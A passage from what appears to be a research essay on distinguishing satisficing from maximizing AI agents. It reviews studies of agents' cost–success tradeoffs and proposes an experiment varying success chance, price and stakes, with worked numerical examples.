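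Overconfidence like this can make an agent's tradeoff rate look much higher than it is. Suppose a coding agent with V = 100 and k = 1 believes continuing will raise its chance of success from zero to 70%. It will pay up to $70 to continue. An observer who knows the real gain is one percentage point might conclude that the agent would pay almost anything for success.

In *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, Vats (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 21 tasks in a computer terminal. At certain points, a cheaper model or a set of rules could advise the agent to check its work, change its approach or give up. The main advice model raised the average cost of an attempt by 19%, while the success rate stayed at 73%. Without any advice, 87% of the runs in which the agent had asked to finish were already correct, so there was often little for a check to find. An agent that stops at that point might be a satisficer,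 or it might be a cost-sensitive maximizer that sees no useful improvement available. With so few tasks, however, the study could have missed a gain of ten percentage points.

None of the advisers told the agent to give up. On the task it always failed, all 15 attempts ran until they hit the time limit or a $1 spending cap. Vats kept the cap and the prices the same throughout, so we don't know whether the agent would have stopped earlier if continuing had cost more.

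The largest of the three studies, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), ran over 80,000 trials with 17 models in an online shop. In each trial, the agent compared two products and put one in the basket. Prices strongly affected the choice, much more than they did for people who chose between the same products. But the agent couldn't decline both products or look for a third, so we can't tell from its choices when it would stop searching.

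In some trials, the instructions added that the user was on a tight budget. Cherep and colleagues report that agents treated such preferences almost as hard rules. An agent that always buys the cheaper product may be comparing prices first and using ratings only to break ties. But the two products' ratings never differed by more than ten percentage points, so a maximizer that cared a lot about money could have made the same choices. To tell the two kinds of agent apart, we would have to widen the gap in quality until the maximizer paid for the better product.

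### Varying chance, price and stakes together

A better experiment would vary the starting chance, the price and the stakes in the same set of offers. Suppose we give a model two finished plans for a repair, one with a better chance of success than the other, and ask it to choose. The better plan always adds four percentage points. We combine:

- three starting chances: 83%, 91% and 95%;
- seven prices for the better plan: nothing, one cent, $1, $3, $10, $30 and $100;
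- two levels of stakes: 1,000 users and 16,000 users.

That makes 42 offers. For each of four agents, the table shows the highest of the seven prices the agent would accept with 1,000 users and with 16,000. Both maximizers have V = 100 at 1,000 users and k = 1.

| Agent | 83% to 87% | 91% to 95% | 95% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer, V proportional to users | $3, then $30 | $3, then $30 | $3, then $30 |
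| Maximizer, V near its ceiling | $3, then $3 | $3, then $3 | $3, then $3 |
| Satisficer that wants 95% and has a $15 budget | $0, then $0 | $10, then $10 | $0, then $0 |
| Agent that puts success first | $100, then $100 | $100, then $100 | $100, then $100 |

We can't identify all four agents from a single row or column of offers. If we tested only the improvement from 91% to 95%, the satisficer and the maximizer near its ceiling would both have a spending limit that didn't change with the stakes. If we never charged $100, we might confuse the agent that puts success first with a maximizer at high stakes. The free offers also help identify the satisficer, because only it might turn one down.

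We can first find the model's aspiration level by offering it small improvements at a low price, from many starting chances of success, and seeing where it stops buying. We then choose the starting chances for the main experiment and collect new answers. Testing the level on the same answers we used to find it could lead us to mistake a random run of refusals for a threshold.

The instructions should describe the task without telling the model to maximize anything or to act only when confident. We should state the chances of success as counts of successful trial runs, let the model reason before it chooses, and present each offer in a separate session. Cherep and colleagues found that which product an agent viewed first could affect its choice, so we should vary the order of the plans.

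The dollar amounts in the prompt may not affect the model's choices. We can check by offering two plans with the same chance of success, one of them $1 cheaper. If the model doesn't reliably choose the cheaper plan, it gives no weight to the money, and we learn nothing from its choice to pay $100. In that case, we could replace the dollars with something that limits the model's work, such as the number of tests it may run afterwards.

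Repeating each of the 42 offers 60 times would require 2,520 choices from each model. A choice between two written plans costs very little to collect. Even if each choice included a real repair, the experiment would cost less than $500 per model at the rate Vats paid, which was about 19 cents per run ($59.46 for 315 runs).

### Trying the test on agents built to satisfice

Before we use this test on a model whose decision rule is unknown, we should check it on agents whose rule we know. The easiest case is a set of simple programs, each following the rule in one row of the table. Language models follow rules less consistently, so we could also instruct a model to follow one of the rules and see whether the test identifies it. Qwen3-8B followed the optimal policy in 94 of the 100 box games when it knew the probabilities, so the analysis should tolerate at least six mistakes in a hundred games.

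The aspiration-based agents that Dima and colleagues designed are harder to tell apart from maximizers, because they have to meet their targets only on average. Suppose we ask one of them for an average chance of success of at least 95% and an average cost of at most $15. If it has a free plan with a 90% chance and a $20 plan with a 99% chance, it can use the $20 plan five times out of nine, for an average chance of 95% and an average cost of about $11. An observer who saw it accept the same offer about half the time might mistake it for a maximizer that was almost indifferent at $20. We can test this by lowering the price to $10. The maximizer would then buy the better plan every time, whereas the satisficer could keep buying it five times out of nine.

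A learning rule for satisficers provides a different check. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) analyse an agent that chooses repeatedly among actions and learns how well each one works. It gives every action the value

(share of past choices) × (average reward − S),

where S is its aspiration level, and then takes the action with the highest value. If some action has done better than S, the agent tends to stay with the one it has used most. If none has, it tends to try the ones it has used least.

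Suppose a coding agent has used one testing tool 32 times with a 60% success rate and another 8 times with an 80% success rate, and the second costs no more than the first. The agent values each tool by multiplying its share of past uses by the number of percentage points its success rate is above S. If S is 50%, the first tool's value is 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the second's is 0.2 × 30 = 6, so the agent keeps using the first. The test should identify it as a satisficer, because its own records show that it could succeed more often at no extra cost.

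The rule has no term for price, so we can use it to check only the part of the test that uses free offers. The result also depends on the aspiration level, S. Shinriki and colleagues point out that satisficing becomes equivalent to optimizing when S is halfway between the average rewards of the best action and the next best. Here the halfway point is 70%. With S set there, the familiar tool's value becomes −8 and the better tool's becomes 2, so the agent switches to the better tool. We therefore need to run the rule at several values of S, including some that both tools meet.
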